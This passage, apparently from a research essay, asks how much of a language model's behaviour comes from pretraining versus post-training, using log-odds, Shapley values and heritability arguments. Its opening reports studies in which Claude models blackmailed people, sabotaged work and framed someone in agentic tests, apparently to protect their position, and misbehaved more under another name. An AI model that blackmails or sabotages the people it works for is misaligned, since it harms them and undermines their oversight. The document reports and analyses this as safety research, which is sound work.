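To improve the safety training, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved an average of 22 percent of the time across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15 percent. Examples in which the assistant also reasoned about its ethics and values reduced it to about 3 percent, and a larger set of them to about 1 percent. The most efficient data, in which the assistant advised a user facing an ethical dilemma, looked much less like the tests. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the temptation examples that included ethical reasoning. This is stronger evidence that broader safety training could have prevented the misbehavior, because the model could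 not have succeeded just by learning to recognize the tests.

Anthropic also trained a smaller Claude model further with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and the model's behavior improved even without the special documents. If Anthropic's safety rewards had been encouraging blackmail, more training on them should have made its behavior worse. The result is weaker evidence against the second hypothesis, because the run used only tasks that targeted harmlessness. A task that rewards a model for finishing its work by any means could still have contributed to the blackmail.

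The role of science fiction is also less certain than the role of pretraining in general. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude most likely learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction, but they did not pretrain a model without it. Good stories could have lowered the blackmail rate even if the habit came from elsewhere, such as the many accounts of people who use a secret to save their jobs. Another result does suggest that the model treated the test as a story in which it had a part to play. In a sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI had a name other than Claude, as if the safety training applied mainly to the Claude character, though the rate was still high under its own name.

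Public accounts of the study attribute the behavior mainly to the texts. Euronews (2026) quoted Anthropic as believing that "the original source of the behaviour was internet text" portraying AI as evil. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) reported that Anthropic thought the behavior was "primarily" the result of training on such text. The experiments don't support that ranking. Changing the documents removed 46 of 65 points, or 71 percent of the blackmail, and changing the safety data removed 19 of 22 points, or 86 percent of the misbehavior. These figures show that either change could have prevented most of the behavior, but they can't show which mattered more, because they come from different models and tests. In the terms used for necessity and sufficiency, both the texts and the gap look highly necessary, so calling the texts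 the source leaves out the other factor that made a difference.

The best reason to name the texts as the cause is that they explain why Claude's misbehavior took the form of blackmail. A gap in safety training leaves a model unprepared for a situation, but it doesn't determine what the model will do there. With the same gap but a different corpus, the model might have protested politely or simply complied.

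The answer changes if we ask why models that behaved well in chats blackmailed people when they acted as agents with tools. The pretraining corpus was the same in both settings, so the gap in safety training explains the difference in behavior.

Models from five companies also showed the behavior at similar rates, which is weak evidence that it came from the pretraining texts. The companies all pretrain on large amounts of internet text, which could be the common cause. But they may also have shared the gap in safety training, if all of them had built that training around chats.

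For Oftedal, which cause to emphasize depends on the purpose of the inquiry. She thought Lewontin was right to stress environments because people were using genetic statistics to argue against spending money on education, and policy could change environments. Sesardic had a better case in cancer research, where the aim was to find factors worth studying further. In the case of blackmail, someone who selects pretraining text has reason to focus on stories about AI, while a company with a finished base model has more reason to focus on safety training. Anthropic controls both stages and has changed both, so its purposes give it little reason to call either one the source.

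### Measuring selection in bits

The superficial alignment hypothesis says that a model learns "almost entirely" in pretraining, without saying what the proportion is a proportion of. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to repair this by measuring information. They define the complexity of a task at a given level of performance as the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that reaches that level. They then define the same quantity for programs that may use a particular model's weights. The difference is the information the model contains about the task:

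information in the model = complexity without the model − complexity with the model

In these terms, the hypothesis is that many tasks would take a very long program from scratch but only a short one with a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, so the researchers looked for short programs that worked, which put an upper limit on that length. Some of these programs contained a compressed prompt, and others contained compressed training examples or small add-on weights. This put the earlier arguments for the hypothesis on a single scale, program length.

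The programs could be very short. Without adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes, or the size of roughly 90 words of plain English text) brought the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to 72.2 percent.

The researchers also compared models with random weights, pretrained models and post-trained ones. For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, the best mathematics score they could reach was 1.1 percent with random weights and 67.6 percent after pretraining. Reaching the pretrained model's best score took a program of about 5 million bits. Programs longer than about 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained model's score. The researchers conclude that pretraining makes strong performance accessible and that post-training greatly shortens the program needed to reach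 it. One reason for caution is that the post-training data included the training examples for these same tests.

The results for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, were less favorable to the hypothesis. Its pretrained version reached its best mathematics score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, roughly enough to store a full new set of weights at 16 bits per parameter. A shorter program that reaches the same score may exist.

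This measure makes the selection view more precise, but it does not give a share of the behavior. Calculating the model's information as a fraction of the total would require the complexity of the task without any model, which Vergara-Browne and colleagues say they have no good way to estimate. The fraction would also change with the level of performance, since the last few points of accuracy can take far more information than the first.

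Even if we knew what fraction of the information pretraining supplied, we would not know what fraction of the behavior it produced. Suppose the shortest program from scratch took a billion bits. The Olmo model would then hold more than 99.999 percent of the information needed for 72.2 percent accuracy. It would not follow that pretraining produced 99.999 percent of the correct answers, because without the last 4,358 bits the model got most of the problems wrong. A few bits can make a small or large difference to behavior. For example, choosing one character out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, whether the characters differ in their punctuation or in their willingness to commit blackmail. The measure shows that selection can take few bits, as the selection view predicts, but it does not show how much selection changes a behavior.

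### Where post-training does more than select

The strictest form of the selection view treats fine-tuning as evidence that updates the base model's expectations about who might be writing. Each training example makes some writers more probable and others less, and the fine-tuned model goes on predicting text with the revised expectations. Marks and colleagues find this form somewhat too strong. In one of their tests, a user promises to flip a coin that will give the model either a task it likes or one it strongly dislikes, and the model has to continue the user's own sentence about how the coin landed. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome leading to the preferred task a probability of 88 percent and the other outcome 1 percent. Its base model typically gave the two outcomes nearly equal probabilities. Post-training had trained the Assistant's responses, yet it also changed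 the model's predictions about how the user's coin would land.

The coin test doesn't rule out looser forms of the view, because the Assistant's traits might have leaked into other text. Studies of new skills test those forms more directly, but Marks and colleagues report that the results conflict. In one study, models struggled to learn encryption schemes that were uncommon in pretraining data, as the selection view would predict. In another, small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch when researchers fine-tuned them on such puzzles. Researchers who compared models' internal activity before and after post-training have also found features that exist only afterward, many related to refusals or false information. These made up less than 1 percent of the features in one study, although a count of features doesn't show how much each one affects behavior.

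Even when post-training changes existing characters, it does more than pick one. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* concludes that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how models respond to persona descriptions and found that, after post-training, a model could react more strongly to personas in general but more weakly to one specific trait. A uniform change in volume could not produce both results. The effects generally kept their direction, however, which suggests that post-training was adjusting something already there.

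The most detailed evidence is about how models use what they represent. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions. He asked the models whether German texts were written by a person or an AI, and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to answer the same question from the models' internal activity. He scored both on a scale where 0 is chance and a negative score means the model tends to rate human texts as more AI-like than AI texts. The probes did well, with median scores of 1.35 on short chat messages, 2.66 on newspaper articles and 3.70 on textbook summaries. The models' own answers often scored near or below chance, and post-training lowered their scores by 0.34 on average.

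Post-training improved answers about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". The probes separated true statements from false ones perfectly in every base model, but the answers of one base model, Apertus, scored −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, its answers scored 4.54, the maximum. OLMo 2's answers rose from 0.80 to 3.36.

So far this supports the first half of the selection view, since the information was already in the base model and post-training changed whether the model used it in its answer. But Laubrock also copied internal activity from the fine-tuned models into the base models to find where the improvement arose. In OLMo 2, copying only the activity at the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, transferred 82 percent of the improvement. Fine-tuning had changed how the model represented a negated statement, and the base model's later layers could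 use the new representation without being changed themselves. In Apertus, the same copying transferred at most 23 percent, and most of the improvement arose in the words after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. The two models thus made a similar gain in different ways, and in OLMo 2 post-training changed something that the selection view attributes to pretraining.

Much can also depend on the content of post-training. In one experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, once with about 2,000 correctly labeled examples of human and AI news articles and once without them. The labels raised the model's score on new articles from −0.30 to 4.28. On chat messages they lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58, because features that mark an article as AI-written tend to point the other way in chats. The model's answers about chats closely followed a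 signal for AI-written news that the base model had already learned in pretraining. Post-training had taught the model to rely on this signal even where it was misleading.

Laubrock considers his results partial support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The authorship findings rest on private texts and on small differences in the models' preferences, since many of the models gave nearly every text the same answer. The negation results use public data and are easier to check. Post-training that teaches a model a new way to use what it knows, or gives it a better representation of "not", does more than select a character. A defender of the selection view could still describe these changes as selection among ways of reading the same information, but if "selection" covers them too, it is hard to say what effect of post-training would count against the view.

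## The case for adding contributions

Some methods produce contributions that add up to a total. One uses the logarithms of probabilities, because the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning can add exactly on that scale. Another estimates how the finished model would differ without a stage's updates, and a third divides the total according to a fixed rule. Developers can learn something useful about training from all three, but turning the results into percentages requires further assumptions.

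### Why log-probabilities add

Left unchecked, reinforcement learning can push a model toward odd text that happens to earn a high score, so developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model. For a prompt x, the quantity to maximize is then

average of { r(x,y) − b log[p(y|x) / p_base(y|x)] }

Here y is a response, r(x,y) is its reward, and p(y|x) and p_base(y|x) are its probabilities under the model in training and the base model. The average runs over the responses of the model in training. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

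To find the maximum, consider the distribution

p*(y|x) = p_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/b) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of p_base(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/b) over all responses, which makes the probabilities total 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives r(x,y) = b log[p*(y|x) / p_base(y|x)] + b log Z(x). When we substitute this into the quantity to maximize, p_base cancels, leaving

b log Z(x) − b × average of log[p(y|x) / p*(y|x)]

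The model in training affects only the last average, which is its KL divergence from p*. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is p* itself. For two responses to the same prompt, Z(x) drops out of the ratio:

log[p(y₁|x) / p(y₂|x)] = log[p_base(y₁|x) / p_base(y₂|x)] + [r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)] / b

This sum is exact. The first term comes from the base model and the second from the reward, and the two do not interact. The best argument for the method is that the logarithmic scale follows from the training objective rather than from convenience. An idealized step of supervised fine-tuning has a similar form. *Weightless Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes that form as multiplicative in probability and additive in logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities.

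An invented example shows how much the scale matters. Suppose each of two ingredients multiplies the odds of a behavior by 10.

| Ingredients | Odds | Behavior rate | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 1% | −4.61 |
| First alone | 0.1 | 9% | −2.30 |
| Second alone | 0.1 | 9% | −2.30 |
| Both | 1 | 50% | 0 |

Each ingredient adds 2.30 to the log-odds whether or not the other is present, so their effects are additive on that scale. In percentage points, the same table has an interaction of 50 − 9 − 9 + 1 = 33 points, and both descriptions are correct.

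The premortem example is not additive on either scale. If its effects added in log-odds, the model with both ingredients would use a premortem in 22 percent of responses instead of 90. The interaction makes up 57 percent of the rise in log-odds, compared with seven eighths of the rise in percentage points. (Some other interactions survive every change of scale.)

The formula does not predict the invented 90 percent because it describes training that has reached its optimum, and real training can stall well before that. Developers commonly sample a group of responses to each prompt and reward the better ones. If every response in a group fails, there is nothing to reinforce. When the model succeeds with probability p, this happens to a group of G responses with probability (1 − p)ᴳ. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) includes this risk in its model of training. With groups of 16, a model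 that uses premortems 2 percent of the time would produce none in 72 percent of groups, while one that uses them 10 percent of the time would produce none in 19 percent.

The formula also applies to individual responses, whereas a behavior includes many. Reward multiplies the odds of a premortem by the average of exp(r/b) over the base model's responses with a premortem, divided by the average over its responses without one. If some premortems receive more reward than others, this factor depends on which ones the base model tends to write. The two terms are fully separate only if all premortems receive one reward and all other responses receive another.

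### Recombining models of different sizes

In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) used the sum to ask what would happen if a developer could combine one model's pretraining with another's fine-tuning. They noted that every fine-tuned model fits the formula, even one trained without reinforcement learning. If we define the reward of a response as b times the logarithm of the ratio of its fine-tuned probability to its base probability, the fine-tuned model is the optimum for that reward.

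This makes the method very general, but it also makes the decomposition true by definition, since it amounts to "fine-tuned = base + (fine-tuned − base)". We learn something about training from it only if the difference taken from one base model still works on another.

To test this, Mitchell and colleagues combined models of different sizes within the same family. One combination was

Llama 2 base, 70B + (Llama 2 chat, 7B − Llama 2 base, 7B)

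where each name stands for that model's log-probabilities and B means billions of parameters. They illustrate the idea with a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model knows that the user wants a place but not which city is right. The small base model also gives a high probability to his year of birth, so subtracting it leaves a preference for places over years. Adding that preference to the large base model, which knows the city, produces the right answer.

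The researchers tested this with three families of models on 256 everyday requests and 256 questions about subjects such as science and history, and GPT-4 judged the responses. Adding the small model's difference to the large base model produced nearly 70 percent of the gain in factual accuracy seen between the small fine-tuned model and the large one. Adding the large model's difference to the small base model mainly improved helpfulness. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 percent of the time on whether a response contained an error, but when the researchers examined 30 disagreements, they found GPT-4 right in 77 percent of them.

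This is good evidence that enlarging the base and enlarging the fine-tuned model have different effects. But the 70 percent is the part of the gap in factual accuracy between two finished assistants that a larger base closes, not the share of factual accuracy that comes from pretraining.

The helpfulness result also makes it hard to treat the difference as post-training's own contribution. If fine-tuning added the same term to every base model, replacing the small model's difference with the large model's would change nothing. The replacement improved helpfulness, so the term seems to depend on which base model was fine-tuned.

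Another group proposed almost the same technique under the name proxy-tuning, according to *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025). Later researchers extended the method beyond a single model family. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) took the difference between a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model before and after post-training and added it to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The combination consistently outperformed both the Llama base model and the small post-trained OLMo.

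Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, transferred long chains of reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model to one with 32 billion. The large model's performance on six benchmarks improved by 21.5 percent in relative terms, and by 24.2 percent when they first trained the small model to correct the large one's mistakes. According to an earlier version of the paper, they added this training because the method can work less well when the two models' output distributions don't match.

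The method has other sources of error. *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* (2025) points out that adding the difference between two small models to a large one recovers the intended model exactly only if the change is linear in the logits. Mitchell and colleagues also had to rescale the probabilities one token at a time, because summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so their result is an approximation. Very improbable tokens cause errors too, since the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be enormous.

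A deeper problem is that pretraining also affects the reward term. Many reward models are fine-tuned language models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama and Gemma score words about agency and communion (connection with others) differently, and traces this to differences between the base models. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that models pretrained on more data gain reward faster as developers use more computation for reinforcement learning.

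The same training problems can affect different models differently. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen base model and an instruction-tuned Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. The base term can be attributed to pretraining alone, but the other term is the effect of post-training on a particular base model, and that effect depends partly on pretraining.

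### From a sum to percentages

Even contributions that add up exactly may not give sensible percentages. Suppose a base model gives a response 1 percent of the time and the fine-tuned model gives it 90 percent of the time. In log-odds, the base term is −4.60, the reward term is +6.79, and the total is +2.20 (all rounded). Dividing each term by the total gives pretraining a share of −209 percent and the reward a share of 309 percent.

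These shares add up to 100 percent, but they depend on where zero falls on the log-odds scale. Zero means an even chance, so the base term is negative whenever the base model gives the response less than half the time. If the fine-tuned model gave it 51 percent of the time, pretraining's share would be about −11,500 percent. At 50 percent, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

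Measuring from a comparison model avoids this. In the example where each ingredient multiplies the odds by 10, the log-odds rise by 4.61 from the model with neither ingredient to the model with both. Each ingredient adds half of that, so "50 percent each" is a reasonable description. But these are shares of the log-odds, and equal increases in log-odds do not produce equal changes in behavior. The first increase of 2.30 raises the rate by 8 percentage points and the second by 41, whichever ingredient comes first.

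### Responses the base model never gives

According to the formula, reward only multiplies the base model's probabilities. If the base model never gives a response (p_base(y|x) is zero), p(y|x) is zero too, however large the reward.

When every response is either right or wrong, reinforcement learning looks a lot like selection. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that as the penalty for diverging from the base model shrinks toward zero, the optimum approaches the base model restricted to correct responses. Reward multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor, so these responses keep the relative frequencies they had after pretraining.

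Taken literally, however, the limit hardly ever applies. Wu, Xuan and colleagues point out in *The Invisible Leash?* (2025) that the usual way of converting a network's scores into probabilities gives every finite response some chance, unless the developer blocks it. Suppose a correct response has a probability of 1 in 10³⁰, its reward is 1, every other reward is 0, and b is 0.01. The reward multiplies the response's odds by exp(100), or about 10⁴³, so the optimal model would give it almost every time. But training uses responses sampled from the model, and no developer could sample enough to expect this one.

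In practice, reinforcement learning is therefore limited when a behavior's starting probability is very low. *SAGE* (2026) describes lines of reasoning that a model samples so rarely that reinforcement learning effectively cannot reach them. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, a model with preparatory fine-tuning put 28.8 percent of its probability on the target before reinforcement learning, and its reward began to climb immediately. The unmodified model began at 3.5 percent, and its reward rose sharply only after about 40 steps but then quickly reached the maximum. A version whose earlier training had suppressed the behavior never recovered it.

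Comparisons of models before and after reinforcement learning mostly show that it makes already plausible outputs more likely. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined the points in a response where the base and trained models' predictions differed most. With one training method, only about 5 percent of the trained model's top-ranked tokens at these points had a probability below 0.01 in the base model, and with another method, almost none did.

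Cheng and colleagues compared the strategies that a Qwen model used on 240 questions, sampling 16 responses to each before and after training. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7 percent of the later responses used a strategy that had not appeared among the 16 earlier ones. That doesn't show that training created these strategies, because a strategy with a probability of 5 percent would be absent from all 16 earlier responses about 44 percent of the time.

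Wu and colleagues used far more samples, in some tests thousands per question. One model they tested, ProRL-1.5B-v2, solved 48 questions that its starting model had never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. An earlier version, ProRL-1.5B-v1, reached 96 percent accuracy on a hard graph-coloring task with a single attempt per question, compared with 12 percent for the starting model. With 2,048 attempts per question, both models solved every question in the task.

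In actual training, the reward term for a response stays near zero if the base model almost never gives that response. The two terms therefore interact even on the scale where the formula adds them exactly, unlike in a simple sum, where a large enough reward term could make up for any value of the base model's term.

### Estimating the effect of removing a stage

In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang and colleagues instead score each stage by how removing it would change the final model's performance. They usually measure performance by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label.

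Finding the exact effect would require retraining the model without each stage in turn. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate it from a record of the original training. For each update, they note how it changed the weights and the optimizer's momentum, which carries part of earlier updates into later ones. They estimate how that change would have passed through every later update, using information about how the gradients vary with the weights. This gives an estimated difference in the final weights, which they multiply by the sensitivity of the model's performance to each weight. The score for a stage is the sum over its updates:

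estimated stage effect = sum of (sensitivity of performance × estimated change in final weights)

The best argument for this method is practical, since developers can compute the changes in the weights once and reuse them for any test example. The scores can also be negative, so developers can use them to identify stages that did harm. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a network to recognize blond hair in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which hair color is correlated with gender. They used the scores to find the parts of training that most increased the network's reliance on gender. Retraining without the top two lowered the log-likelihood of the gender label by 0.113, while retraining without the part that had most reduced this reliance raised it by 0.086.

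They also compared the estimates with the results of retraining on three-stage tasks. They skipped one stage at a time, reran the later ones, and measured the effect. For each stage, they then calculated the correlation between the estimated and measured effects across test examples.

| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair color) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
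| Chest X-rays (enlarged hearts) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The correlations are high for the comments and mixed for the images, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee an accurate share. If the method tripled every estimate for one stage and got another stage exactly right, both correlations would be perfect, but the ratio between the two stages would be wrong by a factor of 3.

None of these tests removed a language model's pretraining. The comment classifier started from a pretrained Gemma 3 model, and its three stages were short rounds of fine-tuning on comments that mentioned a religious, a racial and a gender identity. The CelebA and X-ray networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and each of their stages used 1,000 images. The closest case was an experiment with handwritten digits, in which a small network trained on upright digits in the first stage and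 rotated ones in later stages. The correlation for removing the first stage was 0.95.

The theory also gives reason to doubt that the method would work for pretraining. Zhang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the error:

error ≤ (L D² / 2) × exp[2ηΛ(K − s)]

D is the total size of the changes the stage made directly, η is the largest learning rate, and Λ measures how quickly small differences grow during training. K is the total number of updates, and s is the position of the stage's first update. L depends on the curvature of the gradients and of the performance measure, and grows with K − s. Pretraining comes first and changes the weights enormously, so D and K − s are both large. This is only an upper bound, so the actual error may be much smaller. Zhang and colleagues say the method is most reliable for late stages and stable training, and they leave its use on large models as an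 open question.

The scores add because Zhang and colleagues estimate how performance responds to small changes around the actual training run and extend that response in a straight line. This approximation leaves out products of changes, the terms that capture interactions. In the premortem example, adding the two removal effects would give a drop of 165 points when both ingredients are removed, leaving a behavior rate of −75 percent. The actual drop is 88 points. Adding updates within a stage carries the same risk, though the error may be small if the stage changed the model little.

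### Dividing the total by the Shapley value

The Shapley value makes contributions add up by deciding in advance how to divide the interaction. It starts from a model with neither ingredient, adds the ingredients one at a time, and credits each with the change when it arrives. It then averages these credits over all possible orders. For the premortem example, there are two:

| Order | Credit to the text | Credit to the recipe |
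|---|---|---|
| Text, then recipe | 8 points | 80 points |
| Recipe, then text | 85 points | 3 points |
| Average | 46.5 points | 41.5 points |

The averages add up to the full rise of 88 points, so the text gets 53 percent of the rise and the recipe 47. With two ingredients, this method always gives each one its addition effect plus half of the interaction, which is 38.5 points here. The same calculation in log-odds gives 56 and 44 percent.

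The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that meets four conditions, or axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole change.
- Symmetry: two ingredients get equal shares if they make the same difference in every combination.
- Null player: an ingredient that never makes a difference gets nothing.
- Additivity: if a total score is the sum of two scores, each ingredient's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

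These conditions make a good case for the rule when someone has to divide a fixed sum, such as payment among suppliers of training data. The parties can agree on what is fair before they know how much each will receive. But what is fair to suppliers is a separate question from what caused a behavior. The symmetry condition requires the interaction to be split equally, and the experiments provide no reason to split it that way.

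The calculation can include the order "recipe, then text", even though post-training can only come second, because its orders need not be orders in time. A developer can choose the recipe first and then decide whether to include the text, and the table contains a model trained with the recipe alone. On this reading, the equal split treats the two decisions alike even though one takes effect later. If we instead count only the order in which training happens, the text gets 8 points and the recipe gets 80, or 9 and 91 percent, and these shares also add up to the total.

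That reply doesn't work for whole stages, because post-training without pretraining gives no usable model. Suppose we set that cell to zero, along with the cell for no training at all. Each stage would then get half the credit for any behavior that the base model never shows, whether that behavior is a style of greeting or a willingness to blackmail. If the base model showed the behavior in 10 percent of responses and the assistant in 90 percent, pretraining would get 50 of the 90 percentage points and post-training 40, or 56 and 44 percent of the credit. Pretraining can never get less than half under these assumptions, so we learn little about any particular behavior from its share.

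The shares also depend on how many stages we count. If a behavior appears only when a model has had all three of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, each stage gets a third. Pretraining would get half if we counted the other two as a single post-training stage.

### Two risk factors and a background share

The rule that Luo and colleagues use for smoking and asbestos leads to the same equal split by another route. Besides halving the responsibility when both exposures mattered, it gives everything to an exposure that mattered alone, and nothing to either if the person would have developed cancer anyway. Averaging over these cases gives

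share of smoking = (p₁₁ + p₁₀ − p₀₁ − p₀₀) / 2p₁₁

where p₁₀ is the risk from smoking alone and p₀₁ the risk from asbestos alone. The top of this fraction divided by 2 is smoking's Shapley value, so the share is that value divided by the risk with both exposures. For the premortems, the formula gives 51.7 percent to the text, 46.1 percent to the recipe and 2.2 percent to the background. These are slightly lower than the Shapley percentages because they divide the whole 90 percent rate instead of the 88-point rise.

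The framework does require the shares to add up to one, but only when they include the background. The two exposures by themselves can add up to much less. Luo and colleagues also allow other rules for dividing responsibility, and they compare four of them on the same cancer data:

| Rule | Smoking | Asbestos | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split between active causes | 51.8% | 45.6% | 2.7% |
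| More responsibility for the background | 32.6% | 30.1% | 37.4% |
| Favors blaming smoking | 61.2–62.4% | 35.2–36.5% | 2.4% |
| Favors blaming the workplace | 40.2–41.4% | 56.2–57.4% | 2.4% |

The ranges arise because the four cancer rates don't fully determine the number of cases of each kind. The choice of rule matters much more than this uncertainty and determines which exposure gets the larger share. Luo and colleagues leave that choice to people who know the legal or practical context. They mention a rule from advertising that resembles crediting everything to post-training. Companies often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement a customer clicked, even though earlier advertisements can make customers more responsive to later ones.

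The framework assumes that neither factor affects the other. The premortem text and recipe meet this condition if we treat them as choices the developer made beforehand. The actual processes of pretraining and post-training don't meet it, because post-training builds on pretraining. Like the simple formulas for necessity and sufficiency, the framework also assumes that neither factor ever prevents the outcome.

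The choice of rule matters more when the interaction is large. In the real cancer data, smoking and asbestos together raise the risk by 4.39 percentage points, and the interaction accounts for 3.01 of them. Luo and colleagues tried invented data in which asbestos alone carried a risk of 4 percent instead of 0.67, which leaves an interaction of only −0.32 points. All four rules then gave asbestos the larger share, including the one designed to favor blaming smoking.

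## The case that percentage splits have no determinate meaning

Luo and colleagues compared rules for dividing responsibility, but some critics argue that no rule can give a correct division when two causes interact. Geneticists and philosophers developed this argument in disputes over how much of a trait comes from genes and how much from the environment, and most of it also applies to training stages.

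### Lewontin on bricks and mortar

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin argued that when causes interact, nobody can assign each one an amount of a single result. He gave the example of two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each one laid. But if one man only lays bricks while his partner prepares the mortar, the volumes of brick and mortar in the wall can't tell us how much of it each man built. Lewontin argued that it likewise makes no sense to say how many inches of a man's height he owes to his genes.

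Scientists had avoided this problem by dividing a trait's variance instead, which is the average squared distance of individuals from the population's mean. Heritability is the fraction of that variance that is associated with genetic differences. The psychologist Arthur Jensen had argued from the high heritability of IQ scores (about 80 percent) that the gap in average scores between black and white Americans must reflect genetic differences. Lewontin was replying to arguments of this kind.

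We can calculate the same kind of number for language models by measuring a behavior in a set of finished models and finding what fraction of the variance goes with differences in pretraining. Lewontin objected that such a share describes a particular population in particular conditions. If the mix of genes and environments changes, the share changes, even though they work exactly as they did before.

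### How the sample changes the share

This new set of invented premortem rates covers eight models, one for each combination of two corpora and four post-training recipes. The recipes range from no reward for premortems (A) to a large reward (D).

| Invented behavior rates | Recipe A | Recipe B | Recipe C | Recipe D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus without the text | 10% | 28% | 32% | 50% |
| Corpus with the text | 30% | 48% | 52% | 70% |

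The pretraining text adds 20 points under every recipe, so text and recipe don't interact. Suppose one researcher has only the four models trained with recipes B and C. Their average rate is 40 percent. The text moves a model's rate 10 points above or below that average, which contributes 10² = 100 to the variance. The recipe moves it 2 points either way, which contributes 2² = 4. Pretraining's share of the variance is 100/104, or 96 percent.

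A second researcher has the four models trained with recipes A and D. The average is still 40 percent and the text still contributes 100, but the recipe now moves results 20 points above or below that average and contributes 400. Pretraining's share is 100/500, or 20 percent. With all eight models it would be 33 percent. Each calculation is correct for its own set of models, but a developer couldn't learn from any of these percentages that the text adds 20 points.

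Lewontin made an exception for additive causes, because the differences between genotypes are then the same in every environment. The exception covers the 20 points, which both researchers would find, but not the share, which depends on how much the recipes vary even when the effects are additive.

When the ingredients interact, the average effect also depends on the sample. In the original premortem example, the rates were 2 percent with neither ingredient, 10 percent with the text alone, 5 percent with the recipe alone and 90 percent with both. The table below divides the variance for three populations of models that differ only in how common the ingredients are, assuming that developers choose text and recipe independently.

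| How many models have each ingredient | Text | Recipe | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten | 27.6% | 12.8% | 59.6% |
| Half | 40.3% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Nine in ten | 50.9% | 44.5% | 4.5% |

Lewontin showed that removing one source of variation can increase the total variance. It is therefore wrong to interpret the genetic share of the variance, as people sometimes do, as the amount that would remain if everyone had the same environment. In the population where half the models have each ingredient, the variance is 1,342 squared percentage points. It would rise to 1,806 if every developer adopted the recipe, because the rates would then be 5 and 90 percent, and fall to 16 if every developer dropped it.

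An important cause can also have a share of zero. Bourrat (2019), in *Heritability, causal influence and locality*, gives an example in which one of four genotypes raises the risk of skin cancer. In a population without that genotype, the heritability of the risk is zero. Similarly, if every laboratory pretrained on the same web text, that text could not explain any difference between their models, however much the models' behavior depended on it.

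A high share also doesn't mean that a trait is hard to change. Lewontin pointed out that a simple change in the environment could completely change a trait with a heritability of 1, since otherwise inherited disorders of metabolism would be incurable. By the same reasoning, even if today's models differed in a bias only because of their pretraining, a new round of fine-tuning might still remove it.

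The finding by Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining "mainly" shapes cognitive biases may depend on the two instruction datasets they used. Neither was designed to remove biases. If one had been, fine-tuning could have accounted for much more of the difference in biases.

Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a criticism that applies to Lewontin as well as to his opponents. He invented heights for one of Lewontin's later examples, in which two plant varieties grow in soil from four locations:

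| Invented plant heights | Soil 1 | Soil 2 | Soil 3 | Soil 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| Variety 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Location accounts for 69 percent of the variance, variety for 15 percent and their interaction for 15 percent. If only the first two soils were included, variety would account for 58 percent. Taylor objects that Lewontin moves too easily from such effects to measurable factors. "Location" could stand for nitrogen, drainage or several things at once, and the relevant factors may differ between the two varieties. A "pretraining" share is ambiguous in the same way when the models differ in more than their pretraining text, as those of Itzhak and colleagues did.

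### How much interaction there is

Defenders of heritability can accept these examples and ask how often such cases occur. Neven Sesardic, in a disagreement with Lewontin that Oftedal tried to sort out, holds that the strength of interaction is an empirical question that nobody can settle with hypothetical tables. I think he is right, and the point applies more strongly to training than to human genetics.

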